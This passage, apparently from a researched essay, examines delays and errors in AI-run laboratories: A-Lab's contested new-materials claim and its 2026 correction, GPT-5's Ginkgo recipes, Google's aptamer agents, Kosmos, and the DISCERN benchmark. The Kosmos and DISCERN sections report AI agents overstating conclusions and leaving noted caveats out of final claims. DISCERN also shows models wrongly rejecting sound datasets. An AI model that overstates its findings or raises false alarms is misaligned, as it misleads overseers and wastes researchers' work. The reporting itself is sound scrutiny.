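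Queues add to the wait and can be hard to see from outside. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, note that many automated laboratories still schedule tasks in a simple sequence, so several experiments wait for one robotic arm or instrument while other equipment stands idle. At Ginkgo, a busy laboratory could stretch the incubation from 20 hours to 30, which also changed the experiment slightly. GPT-5 received the actual incubation times only from the fourth round on.

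Reagents have to arrive before the robots can use them. Ginkgo bought its DNA template in bulk from an outside supplier. GPT-5 also proposed using enzymes to regenerate or make expensive ingredients, but most of these enzymes were not on sale and the team left them out. An overseer will never get results for the omitted enzymes, so it would be a mistake to count those suggestions as right or wrong.

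Stoppages add to the delay. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting material runs out at A-Lab, work halts and a graduate student gets an alert. The robots can't always reset themselves, so the length of a stoppage may depend on whether the student is awake and can solve the problem through a camera. Lee and colleagues write that existing platforms generally shut down the entire system when they detect a safety problem, even a minor one. They knew of none that could clean up a spill or reroute a sample by itself. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting operating time, when a procedure is running, separately from calendar time, which includes the interruptions. Calendar time determines how long someone must wait to decide whether to believe a claim.

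Human work is probably the hardest part to speed up with equipment. Lee and colleagues report that in most workflows that use generative AI, human experts still have to turn the AI's candidates into instructions a laboratory can carry out. Then someone has to interpret the results. A plate reader gives readings immediately, but a weak signal could mean either a bad recipe or badly dispensed liquid. At Ginkgo, people had to test the stock solutions by hand.

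Long delays may also make people worse overseers, though the evidence here is one scientist's impression. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, told Scientific American that people who wait three months for an answer do not stay intellectually engaged, and that those who get rapid answers ask different questions.

### How much do these laboratories speed up research?

Reports of how far self-driving labs accelerate research range from twofold to a thousandfold. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, tried to make sense of such claims by collecting published comparisons. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

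AF = experiments needed by the reference method / experiments needed by the self-driving lab

The acceleration factor is the number of experiments random choice needs to find a material with a given level of performance, divided by the number the algorithm needs to reach the same level. If random choice takes 60 experiments and the algorithm takes 10, the factor is 6. The median in the reviewed literature is also 6, with values from 1.3 to 100.

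The algorithms are usually compared with random choice, which no competent chemist would use. Comparisons with people are less favorable, and any advantage may not appear in the first few experiments. The factor of 1.3 comes from a simple problem with a single temperature to adjust, where human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed 10. In a harder problem with ten dimensions, 50 expert chemists got 15% higher yields than the algorithm over the first five experiments. The algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

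The factor of 100 comes from a simulated campaign, based on a model of real experimental data, in which 100 well-chosen steps did as well as 10,000 random ones. In one study of tough 3D-printed structures, the factor is 18 or 56, depending on which result the two methods have to match. These comparisons often leave out the experiments that researchers did beforehand to set up the laboratory and decide what range of conditions to search. Adesiji and colleagues found 111 self-driving-lab studies, of which only about 40% made any direct effort to benchmark performance.

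More importantly for feedback delay, the acceleration factor counts experiments, not days. If the factor is again 6 and each experiment lasts, for example, two weeks, an algorithm that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment needs 20 weeks to run 10 experiments. A laboratory with 60 stations could run all 60 random experiments at once and finish in two weeks. The accelerated search would use much less material but take ten times as long. Most real laboratories choose experiments in batches, which saves fewer experiments than choosing one at a time but requires fewer waits.

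In 2024, Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani proposed seven measures to standardise how self-driving labs report their performance. According to *Do AI-driven chemistry labs actually work?*, a news item on the proposal, these include the degree of autonomy, how long the system runs without help, throughput, precision and how much material each experiment uses. NC State, where they did the work, says they also want labs to compare the algorithm that chooses their experiments with a baseline such as random sampling.

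The news item explains throughput as how long the system takes to run a single experiment, which is easy to misread. A plate of 384 reactions that incubates for 20 hours produces one result about every three minutes on average, but each reaction still takes at least 20 hours. A reader who wants to know when an answer will come needs the 20-hour figure, which is easy to leave out when publishing the average.

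Other measures try to capture what a laboratory learns. *Return on Experiment* proposes dividing the information gained from an experiment by the experiment's cost, so that useful negative results count. Xu and colleagues suggest counting independently confirmed claims per unit of budget, including the cost of confirmation. This would be closer to what an overseer needs, because a laboratory that doubled its experiments but confirmed no more claims would show no improvement, despite its higher throughput. Xu and colleagues also want parallel capacity reported separately from any speed-up, because adding instruments can raise an acceleration figure while confirmed findings per dollar fall.

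### The wait for someone else to repeat it

All these figures are for a laboratory's first result. Independent replication comes much later, and robots in the first laboratory do not shorten that delay.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology began in 2013 with a plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. By its final report in 2021, it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. None of the original papers described an experiment in enough detail for the replicators to write a full protocol without asking its authors for more information. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which started in 2018, involved more than 50 laboratories and focused on a few common biomedical methods. Its 2025 results covered 47 experiments.

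These durations cover whole projects, and a single replication would normally take less time. Much of the work was organising the laboratories and obtaining protocols and materials, rather than waiting for cells. A second group could probably test Ginkgo's cheapest recipe overnight once it had suitable lysate and DNA. Still, the seven or eight years suggest that a quick experiment won't necessarily be replicated soon.

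Automated laboratories could in principle do better, since their software already holds exact instructions that another laboratory might download. Lee and colleagues explain that this does not yet work well because instructions often depend on particular hardware, and small differences in how an oven heats or how precisely a sensor reads can change the outcome. Laboratories also store data in their own formats.

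Some results can be checked without a new experiment. Soon after the A-Lab paper came out at the end of November 2023, a chemist in London raised serious doubts about it by examining the published data. The experiments had taken 17 days, but the formal correction did not appear until 2026, more than two years after they ended.

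## What happened when outsiders checked A-Lab's materials?

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. *Nature* published the paper online on 29 November 2023.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. The team chose compounds that the database marked as theoretical, meaning they had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large catalogue of known crystals. They also removed any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that these checks were not exhaustive, but wrote that to the best of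 their knowledge nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

### How A-Lab decided that it had made a compound

A-Lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction, which measures how strongly a powder scatters X-rays at each angle. Crystals scatter strongly only at certain angles, so the result is a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. Chemists call each distinct crystalline substance in a sample a phase. If a powder contains several phases, their patterns overlap, and someone has to work out which peaks belong to which phase.

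Two programs analyzed A-Lab's X-ray diffraction patterns. The first used a neural network, which the team trained afresh for each target on simulated patterns of known compounds that shared the target's elements. They also simulated the target's pattern from its predicted structure because they had no measured one. The program ran 100 slightly different versions of the network and chose the phase that most of them predicted.

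The second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. This method starts with a proposed set of crystal structures and calculates the pattern they would produce. It then adjusts quantities such as the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each phase until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The result includes an estimate of the target's share of the sample by weight. If the estimate was 50% or less, A-Lab tried another recipe, if any remained. If it was above 50%, A-Lab stopped working on that target, so a mistaken success would have ended the search.

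Refinement usually takes expert judgement. A-Lab gave the job to a reinforcement-learning agent that was rewarded only for reducing the mismatch between the two patterns. Szymanski and colleagues say in their supplement that they trained this agent on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide. They tested it on three mixtures of two known compounds, and it estimated the proportions reasonably well. Many of A-Lab's targets were much harder, with four or more elements and samples full of by-products.

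### What the critics found

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted his doubts on X. He also wrote to *Nature* and told the news site VentureBeat that some of the fitted models were "utterly, completely different" from the data. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, offered to work with him on a fuller analysis. They and their co-authors published it in March 2024 as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues).

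The critics had none of A-Lab's powders, but they could check the work because the Berkeley team had published its diffraction plots and structure files. Leeman and colleagues turned the plots back into numbers and did their own refinements for some of the compounds. They acknowledged that the recovered data were poorer than the originals and that their fits were not definitive.

Leeman and colleagues analyzed the 41 compounds from A-Lab's run and two more that people made afterwards by reheating the ingredients or regrinding A-Lab's product. The Berkeley team had estimated that the target made up more than half of the sample for 36 of these 43 compounds. It made up less for the other seven, so the published total of 41 included compounds that had missed A-Lab's own threshold. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that had met it.

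| Problem | What it means | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | The calculated pattern clearly disagrees with the measured one, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| Changed structure | The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence of order | The sample may be a known compound in which the same elements are mixed at random | 24 |
| Already reported | The identification is right, but the compound was in the literature | 3 |

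Ba₂ZrSnO₆, an oxide of barium, zirconium and tin, had three of these problems. The published fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known phases, two of which were unreacted starting materials. They estimated that only 21% of the sample was a phase with the target's composition, and in that phase the zirconium and tin were randomly mixed.

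### A compound related to an old pigment

The most common problem was missing evidence that the materials were ordered. A crystal is a repeating arrangement of sites, each holding an atom. In an ordered crystal, each kind of site holds one element, while in a disordered one, two elements share the same kind of site at random. Disorder is common in real materials but hard to handle in the calculations behind the Materials Project, which cannot put half an atom of tin and half an atom of antimony on one site. The database therefore lists only ordered structures.

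One of A-Lab's 41 compounds was Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, an oxide of tin, antimony and lead. Chemists had already reported Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅ in 1986, with tin and antimony mixed at random. Doubling every number in that formula gives Pb₄Sn₂Sb₂O₁₃, the same composition as A-Lab's compound. In the structure predicted for A-Lab's compound, tin and antimony each have their own sites. The compound could be new only if its tin and antimony were arranged that way.

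X-ray diffraction is a poor way to tell whether the tin and antimony atoms in a compound are ordered or disordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony have almost the same number of them, so exchanging one for the other barely changes the pattern. Leeman and colleagues compared the calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered forms and found them almost identical, apart from some very weak extra peaks in the ordered one. They then showed that A-Lab's measured pattern fits a mixture of the known disordered compound and tin oxide. Since known substances explained the data, they saw no reason to infer a new one.

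A-Lab had most likely made a relative of Naples Yellow, a pigment based on lead and antimony. The ancient Egyptians used versions of this pigment, including some that contained tin. The ordered compound has not been ruled out, but there was no evidence that A-Lab had made a new compound.

With other compounds, the X-ray pattern can distinguish the two forms. If the magnesium and nickel in Mg₃NiO₄ were ordered, there should be a peak near 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. The spacing of the atoms also fits a random mixture. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide form mixed crystals in any proportion, and by a rule of thumb called Vegard's law, the length of the crystal's repeating unit changes evenly from one pure oxide to the other. It is 4.2140 ångströms for magnesium oxide, 4.1718 for nickel oxide and 4.2031 in the team's structure file for Mg₃NiO₄. The share of nickel among the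 metal atoms is then about

(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

One nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms would be 0.25. The composition was right, but the arrangement was that of a mixed oxide chemists have studied for many years. (This was one of the two compounds made with human help.)

Leeman and colleagues accepted that A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted. All three were already in the literature, so by their count A-Lab had made no new materials.

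### Ceder's reply

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, answered Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he shared more data, which he argued confirmed the reported compounds. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples", but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, rather than what a person could do with its data.

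This is a reasonable defence of the paper as a demonstration of autonomy. If experts had quietly redone every fit, readers would have learned less about what the software could do. But the paper also made a claim about chemistry, and the refinements were the main evidence for it. A reader who wants to know whether a compound exists needs the best available analysis, whoever does it. Ceder's group also made a more modest claim, that A-Lab offers a quick way to prove a substance can be made before human chemists take over. Leeman and colleagues rejected this too, because in their view the published data did not prove it.

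Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, thought the approach deserved a high-level publication, but she told Chemistry World that it seemed better suited to molecular compounds, whose structure changes obviously when their composition does. In inorganic solids, one element can replace another while the structure stays much the same. Until AI systems are trained to allow for this, she said, a knowledgeable person has to determine what a laboratory has made.

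### What the correction changed

*Nature* published a correction to the A-Lab paper in January 2026, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026). In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed A-Lab's conclusion for 36 of its 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive. Reviewers assessed the re-analysis after the original paper was published. The team removed one further compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They also clarified that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

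The title changed too, and the paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

| | 2023 version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Last words of the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made in the 17-day run | 41 | 36, with 4 more inconclusive |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

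The 36 confirmed compounds are a different set from the 36 in the critics' table, which leaves out the partial successes and includes the two compounds made with human help. Dairaghi also gives a misattribution rate of 12%, apparently five of the original 41. That figure is misleading because one of the five is the compound that had been in the training data, and the other four may or may not have been in the samples.

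A one-sentence summary on the corrected paper's page in PubMed Central, a public archive of journal articles, still gives the 2023 figures of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets for A-Lab.

### Was it made, and was it new?

The critics were right about novelty, and the team has largely conceded the point. The corrected supplement lists earlier publications on the targets. By a count of its entries, it gives earlier work on the same or a closely related composition for 38 of the 42 compounds that were either reported as made by A-Lab or made later with human help. Some of these are only near matches, and one publication appeared after the team had submitted its paper. Still, the list is hard to reconcile with the original statement that 52 of 58 targets had no previous reports.

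Whether A-Lab made its targets is harder to settle, because the two sides could agree on a material's structure and still disagree about whether it matches the target. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target because, they say, the databases can represent only ordered structures, even for materials that are disordered in practice. Under this rule, the tin, antimony and lead oxide from 1986 would count as a success. Leeman and colleagues would call it a failure, because A-Lab set out to make an ordered compound.

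The critics have good reason to distinguish ordered from disordered structures, since disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic behaviour. The real powder might lack a property that was calculated from the ordered structure.

For the compounds in the third row of the critics' table, the original paper's claim to have made new materials is unsupported whether or not disorder matters. If disorder doesn't matter, A-Lab may well have made the targets, but other chemists had made them first. If it does matter, the targets may be new, but the X-ray patterns don't show that A-Lab made them. The corrected paper takes the first reading and no longer claims that these compounds are new.

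The correction provides better evidence about the poor fits than the critique does. The critics worked from digitised plots and refined only some of the patterns. The team had the original data and redid the refinement for every reported success, comparing the target with other known phases that might explain the peaks. In the 36 confirmed cases, they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target. Most of the samples therefore probably contained the target in some form, but many also contained prominent by-products, and the re-analysis does not show that the samples were pure.

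The re-analysis is not an independent replication, because the same team re-examined the same measurements. The critics did not remake any of the compounds either. Leeman and colleagues do mention a separate preprint by Yamamoto and colleagues on Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, another of the 41. Yamamoto's group determined the compound's structure and found a different arrangement from the one predicted.

A-Lab's achievement was real, but narrower than first claimed. It planned and carried out syntheses for compounds whose recipes were not in its planning data, and it probably produced most of them in some form. Known compounds are quite a good test of that ability because chemists can compare the product with an established structure. The original paper presented the results as discoveries, which require much stronger evidence.

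### Seventeen days of experiments, two years of argument

More than 25 months passed between the paper's publication and its correction, about 45 times as long as the run itself. Most of that time went into working out what the experiment had shown and getting the published record changed, rather than waiting for experiments to finish. Palgrave found serious problems within days, and the full critique was in print just over three months after the paper. The re-analysis used the diffraction patterns from the original run.

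Having the powders did not settle the dispute, partly because a diffraction pattern alone does not identify a compound. As Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dara*, diffraction gives information about structure but not directly about composition, and several combinations of phases can often fit one pattern. Repeating the scan would produce the same peaks and the same ambiguity, so some cases need a different kind of measurement. The four inconclusive compounds were still unresolved after two years because the team could not identify them from X-ray diffraction alone.

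Measuring the elements in a sample is an obvious additional check, and Leeman and colleagues note that several chemical societies require it for newly reported materials. But it works best on a pure sample. Many methods average over the whole powder, so a mixture might have the right overall proportions of elements and contain none of the target. *Accurate SEM‑EDS Quantification, Automation, and Machine Learning Enable High‑Throughput Compositional Characterization* describes measuring each phase in a powder quickly and accurately as an unsolved problem that limits autonomous laboratories.

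The other obstacle was defining the terms. People have to decide, preferably before the run, whether a disordered version of a predicted compound counts as that compound, and whether "new" means absent from a database or unknown to chemists. No instrument can settle these questions. Leeman and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a new material say how it is new and provide evidence for that difference. For example, a claim that a material is new because of how its atoms are ordered needs evidence of that order.

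Ceder's group has since built Dara, a program that deals with part of the problem. It searches through combinations of phases, adding one at a time and running a refinement on the promising ones. By default it considers up to five phases and stops adding them when the fit no longer improves enough. It then reports every combination that fits well, including any mixtures of known compounds. Choosing between them takes human experts or further measurements.

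This answers one of the critics' main complaints, that A-Lab had looked for confirmation of its target without properly testing the alternatives. But it also sends the hardest samples back to people, and A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if human analysis limits its speed.

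## What other errors can come between an idea and a reported result?

The errors at A-Lab came from how software identified the products and how people described them as new. Errors can also enter earlier, when an agent designs the experiment, when robots or people run it and measure the outcome, or when they omit controls that would expose a false lead. Even with good data, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion or report something another group already knew. Recent projects document an error at each of these stages, and the errors differ in who noticed them and how late.

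### Two plates that could not have worked

Two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo's robots had basic flaws that the validation program missed. In one, according to Smith and colleagues, GPT-5 tried to make room for other reagents by overriding the fixed volume of a buffer that every reaction needed. The reactions came out larger than the experiment allowed. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The wells got glucose and ribose but no building blocks for RNA, so they made no protein.

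The team found both flaws only after the robots had run the plates. They then changed the validation program so that the buffer error could not recur. A rule about volumes might not catch the flaw in the other plate, because a robot can dispense glucose and ribose without difficulty.

Two flawed plates in 480 is about 0.4%, and each lost only 312 reactions. But that rate counts only the flaws somebody found, and a plate with no protein on it is easy to notice. If a milder mistake had cut every yield on a plate by a third, its 78 recipes would have looked mediocre, and GPT-5 might have stopped using ingredients that were fine.

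Google's aptamer study had a design flaw of this less obvious kind. In one pool of DNA, 18.8% of the designed strands were missing from the sequencing data. An agent found that nearly all the missing strands could fold back on themselves, which blocks the chemical process that builds DNA one base at a time. After the agents stopped proposing such strands, the missing share fell to 1.8%. Cutts and colleagues sequenced the pool both before and after the binding test, so they could tell these strands from ones that had failed to bind. Production failures are a bigger problem in protein studies. Cutts and colleagues cite figures of 60–80% for protein designs that cells fail to produce or fold properly, and such a failure doesn't show whether the design would have bound its target.

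### Noise that repeats remove, and errors that they don't

GPT-5 noticed variation of more than 40% between copies of the same recipe in Ginkgo's first plates, and people cut the variation to a median of 17% by changing the stock solutions. After that, variation stayed below 30% in 90% of the plates in the initial screen.

A rough calculation shows why the fix mattered. The uncertainty in an average of four copies is half the variation between single copies, and the uncertainty in the difference between two such averages is about 1.4 times that. At 40% variation, two equally good recipes would typically differ by about 28% by chance. The best recipe eventually beat the previous record by 27%, so a real improvement of that size would have been indistinguishable from chance variation. At 17% variation, the typical chance difference is about 12%, so a 27% improvement would usually be visible.

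Some recipes' yields still varied widely between copies at the end of the study. Of the six recipes that Smith and colleagues list as their best, the one with the highest yield in the small screening wells averaged 0.78 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 0.58 over eight copies. The next highest averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Choosing the highest average from thousands of noisy results tends to favour recipes that scored well by chance, which is a reason to retest the top recipes, as the team did.

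Retesting doesn't help if the error is the same every time. In Google's robot study, a person found a dilution error of this kind on video. About 69% of the dye carried over at each of eleven steps, instead of 50%. The final well should have held about 1/2,000 of the starting concentration, but it would have held about 1/60 if the measured rate had held through all eleven steps. If the dye had been a drug, every dose would have been wrong, and repeating the procedure would have produced the same wrong doses.

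Delley and colleagues point out that repeating the experiment would not have shown that the agent was wrong to suspect one pipette channel. That channel seemed to deliver about 28% too little dye every time because the other seven were delivering about 41% too much. The agent got the right answer only by running a new experiment to test whether one channel was delivering too little or the other seven too much.

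Such errors are easy to see in experiments with food colouring, but in biology the correct reading is usually unknown. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems. Repeating a measurement may not reveal a mix-up, because ten measurements of a mislabelled sample can agree closely.

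### Google's false lead

张 describes how Google's system identified molecules as better at binding myoglobin, then found from added controls that they did not really recognise the target. The underlying paper largely supports this account.

In the test, people attached myoglobin to tiny magnetic beads, mixed in the pool of DNA, washed away whatever did not stick, and sequenced the rest. DNA can stick to the bead as well as to the protein, so the laboratory also tested the pool on bare beads. Without a correction for bead binding, the share of strands that became at least twice as common rose from 6.5% in the first round to 12.4% in the second. After Cutts and colleagues made the correction, the hit rate among new designs fell from 10.2% (20 of 196) to 3.7% (9 of 244).

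The agents' designs for myoglobin also compared poorly with DNA designed for other proteins. In the second round, 17 of the 183 strands designed for myoglobin bound to it (9.3%), compared with 72 of the 517 designed for other proteins (13.9%). These 72 seem to be the "cross-reactive" binders in the paper's total of 89, although its caption defines specificity as binding only to the intended target. On either reading, the myoglobin designs had the lower binding rate.

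An agent diagnosed the problem from the raw counts without human help. It found that 97% of the cross-reactive binders were G-quadruplexes, the folded shape the agents had been favouring, and concluded that they were sticking indiscriminately. It could do this only because people had included the controls and run them at the bench. The word "added" in the newspaper account is slightly misleading, because according to the paper's methods, the laboratory used bare beads and a second protein from the first round and added a third protein in the second round. A larger change was that the agents subtracted the binding to bare beads before deciding what to design for the third round.

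Using a control correctly also takes judgement. The same agent warned against applying the bead correction to the thrombin data, where strands that stuck more to the beads tended to bind thrombin less. The correction would have created false positives, so the agent proposed a different rule.

If nobody makes the correction, the error can spread into later work. A classifier trained on uncorrected early results learned to favour the runs of G that form G-quadruplexes, and its predictions on later pools were reversed. Training it on more uncorrected data would have made it more confident in those predictions.

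The agents' third-round recovery on myoglobin, to a hit rate of 33.5%, is less certain than the similar improvement on thrombin. All four published thrombin binders worked in the team's test, but none of the four published myoglobin binders did, so the myoglobin test had no independent example of success. The team also remeasured individual strands for thrombin but not for myoglobin. It did not test whether the myoglobin binders also stick to closely related proteins such as haemoglobin, which matters for many uses.

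### Correct analyses and wrong conclusions

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, works on data that people have already collected. Given a dataset and an objective, it alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which each statement cites either a paper or its own code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025, *Kosmos*) measured the system's accuracy by asking scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos cited, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves.

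| Type of statement | Number checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

(The paper gives the total and the percentages, and the other numbers follow from those.)

The overall accuracy of 79.4% is a poor guide to any single statement. It mostly reflects data analyses, but readers will probably care more about the interpretations, since a laboratory would act on these. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The sample also came from reports that Kosmos's developers considered representative, and the developers clarified some badly worded statements before the scientists gave a final verdict.

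In one of the paper's examples, Kosmos analyzed the data well but drew an overconfident conclusion. It received measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice, some of which had been cooled in a way that protects the brain from injury. Its numbers matched the original researchers' almost exactly, and both concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were making new nucleotides from scratch, because it found no strong correlation between the raw materials and the products. But the dataset recorded only how much of each molecule was present at one moment. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out new production would have required measuring how fast the molecules were being made.

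Mitchener and colleagues also found that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. A typical account of one discovery contains 25 claims. If the accuracy in the sample is typical, about five are wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. The researchers know of no automated method that can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant, and they describe the expert review needed instead as slow.

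This is still easier to manage than a bad wet-lab result. An expert with the dataset can repeat an analysis in hours, and can see without waiting for an experiment that a conclusion goes beyond the data.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Kosmos dates from November 2025, and models have improved since. *DISCERN*, a September 2026 benchmark by Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 203 tasks built from real, public life-science data. The researchers had planted problems in many of the datasets and analyses.

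| Level | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 79 | Decide whether a dataset is sound, and repair it if possible | 60.8% |
| Analysis | 102 | Get a correct result despite misleading data or unsuitable tools | 34.2% |
| Hypothesis | 22 | Propose an explanation that fits the evidence, and defend or revise it under criticism | 0.6% |

In one analysis task, the agent has to find the regions of a genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The mark covers broad stretches of DNA, but the software looks for narrow peaks by default. The program still runs without an error and produces a list that looks complete, so someone who checked only that the code had run would accept it. The list is wrong because it breaks the broad regions into fragments and underestimates how much of the genome carries the mark.

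Agents often recognised such problems but didn't fully account for them in their conclusions, an example of what Li calls claim drift. In 425 evaluations of analysis tasks with a planted problem, the agent got full marks for identifying the problem. In 126 of these (30%), it got only half marks for how well its conclusions reflected the limits of the analysis. An overseer who finds a caveat in an agent's notes therefore can't assume that the agent allowed for it in the final claim.

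The models also made the opposite mistake of rejecting sound data. They accepted the benchmark's sound datasets in only 19 of 64 evaluations. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest overall score, accepted one of eight, and Claude Opus 5 accepted five of eight. With so few sound datasets per model, the ranking is uncertain, but the tendency to raise false alarms is clear. A false alarm wastes only a few minutes if it concerns a spreadsheet, but weeks if it leads a laboratory to throw out a good batch of data and repeat an experiment.

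The hypothesis tasks included evidence that conflicted with the model's stated expectations. In some, Huang and colleagues had altered a well-known relationship between a gene and a trait, and changed the supporting statistics to match. Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis in 92% of these cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Neither habit suits a laboratory, because surprising data can be an error or a discovery, and an agent that responds the same way almost every time isn't distinguishing between them.

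The figure of 0.6% understates the models' ability, because a perfect hypothesis score requires full marks for evidence, reasoning and novelty together. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73 out of 100 at this level. But the benchmark was also easier in one respect, because Huang and colleagues tested the three levels separately. Agents writing hypotheses worked from reference analyses the researchers had prepared, so they did not have to build on their own earlier mistakes.

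### Who found the enzymes first?

A correct result can still be wrongly described as new or credited to the wrong party. Anthropic announced its CRISPR-like enzyme system in September 2026, after about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to Hunt. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

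Anthropic responded in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. If so, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents in either of the two most obvious ways. But this does not address Mestre's own explanation, that people at Anthropic could have steered the agents towards a promising family of enzymes. They could have done so without knowing anything about the Copenhagen work, and the discovery would then be genuine but less autonomous than it sounded.

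Independent discovery is also quite possible, since the DNA databases are open to everyone. Two groups finding the same pattern separately would strengthen the claim, but the second finding adds much less if information passed from one group to the other. So whether the discoveries were independent affects how much people should believe the result, as well as who should get credit for it.

Settling this would take records of what people told the agents to look for, and when; experiments on the enzymes can't settle it. Anthropic could not have found the overlap through a literature search because the Copenhagen work was unpublished, so the objection had to come from someone who already knew about that work.

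Kosmos reproduced three findings that other researchers had already made. Mitchener and colleagues reported that it had not accessed the relevant manuscripts during its runs, and that two of the findings were unpublished or were published after the underlying language models' training data ended. This makes it less likely that Kosmos was remembering the answers, but it can't show how much the people who wrote the objective and prepared the data had steered it toward the findings.

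### When the measurement is right but the vessel is wrong

An experiment with a sensible design, working robots, controls in place, and an analysis everyone agrees on can still mislead people if it measures a proxy for the quantity they want to know.

Ginkgo's robots screened recipes in plates with 384 small wells, but the headline cost of $422 per gram came from tests in 2-millilitre tubes. The reaction volume was 20 microlitres in both. The main difference was probably oxygen, because the liquid in a tube has about five times as much surface for its volume as the liquid in a small well. The table compares three of GPT-5's recipes with Jewett's. The last column is an illustration that divides the cost of a litre of each mixture by its yield in the small wells.

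| Recipe | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in small wells (g/L) | Cost per gram in tubes | Implied cost per gram in small wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewett's record | 2.39 | about 0.25 | $698 | about $6,700 |
| GPT-5's cheapest in tubes | 3.04 | 0.29 | $422 | about $4,400 |
| GPT-5's most consistent across vessels | 3.04 | 0.72 | $430 | about $1,800 |
| GPT-5's highest yield in small wells | 2.77 | 0.78 | $466 | about $1,700 |

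The cheapest recipe made ten times as much protein in a tube as in a small well. Its eight copies in small wells had a standard deviation of only 0.01 grams per litre, so noise doesn't explain the difference. The measurements accurately showed how well the recipe works in a small well.

The choice of vessel also changes which recipe looks best. In tubes, the first of GPT-5's recipes in the table is slightly cheaper than the second. In small wells, it would cost more than twice as much per gram. The size of the improvement changes even more. The most consistent recipe beat Jewett's by 188% in small wells but by only 27% in tubes. Someone who had seen only the screening data would have reported a nearly threefold increase in yield. (Jewett's figure for small wells is an estimate from a graph, and comes from a different laboratory.)

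Smith and colleagues knew about the oxygen problem, which Jewett's group had described. From the fourth round on, they retested some of the best recipes in larger wells and in tubes, and gave GPT-5 the results from the larger wells. Despite its faults, the screen led to recipes that beat the record in tubes. But the tubes are also a proxy. A company making a protein by the litre would need to know how the recipe behaves at that scale and with its own protein instead of the fluorescent one, which was chosen partly because it is easy to measure.

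### Better tests or more tests?

Drug discovery has had this problem for decades. A chemist can test a compound on an isolated protein in an afternoon, but the goal is to help patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, asked why the cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory methods improved enormously. Drugs are also more likely to fail in clinical trials now than they were in the 1970s.

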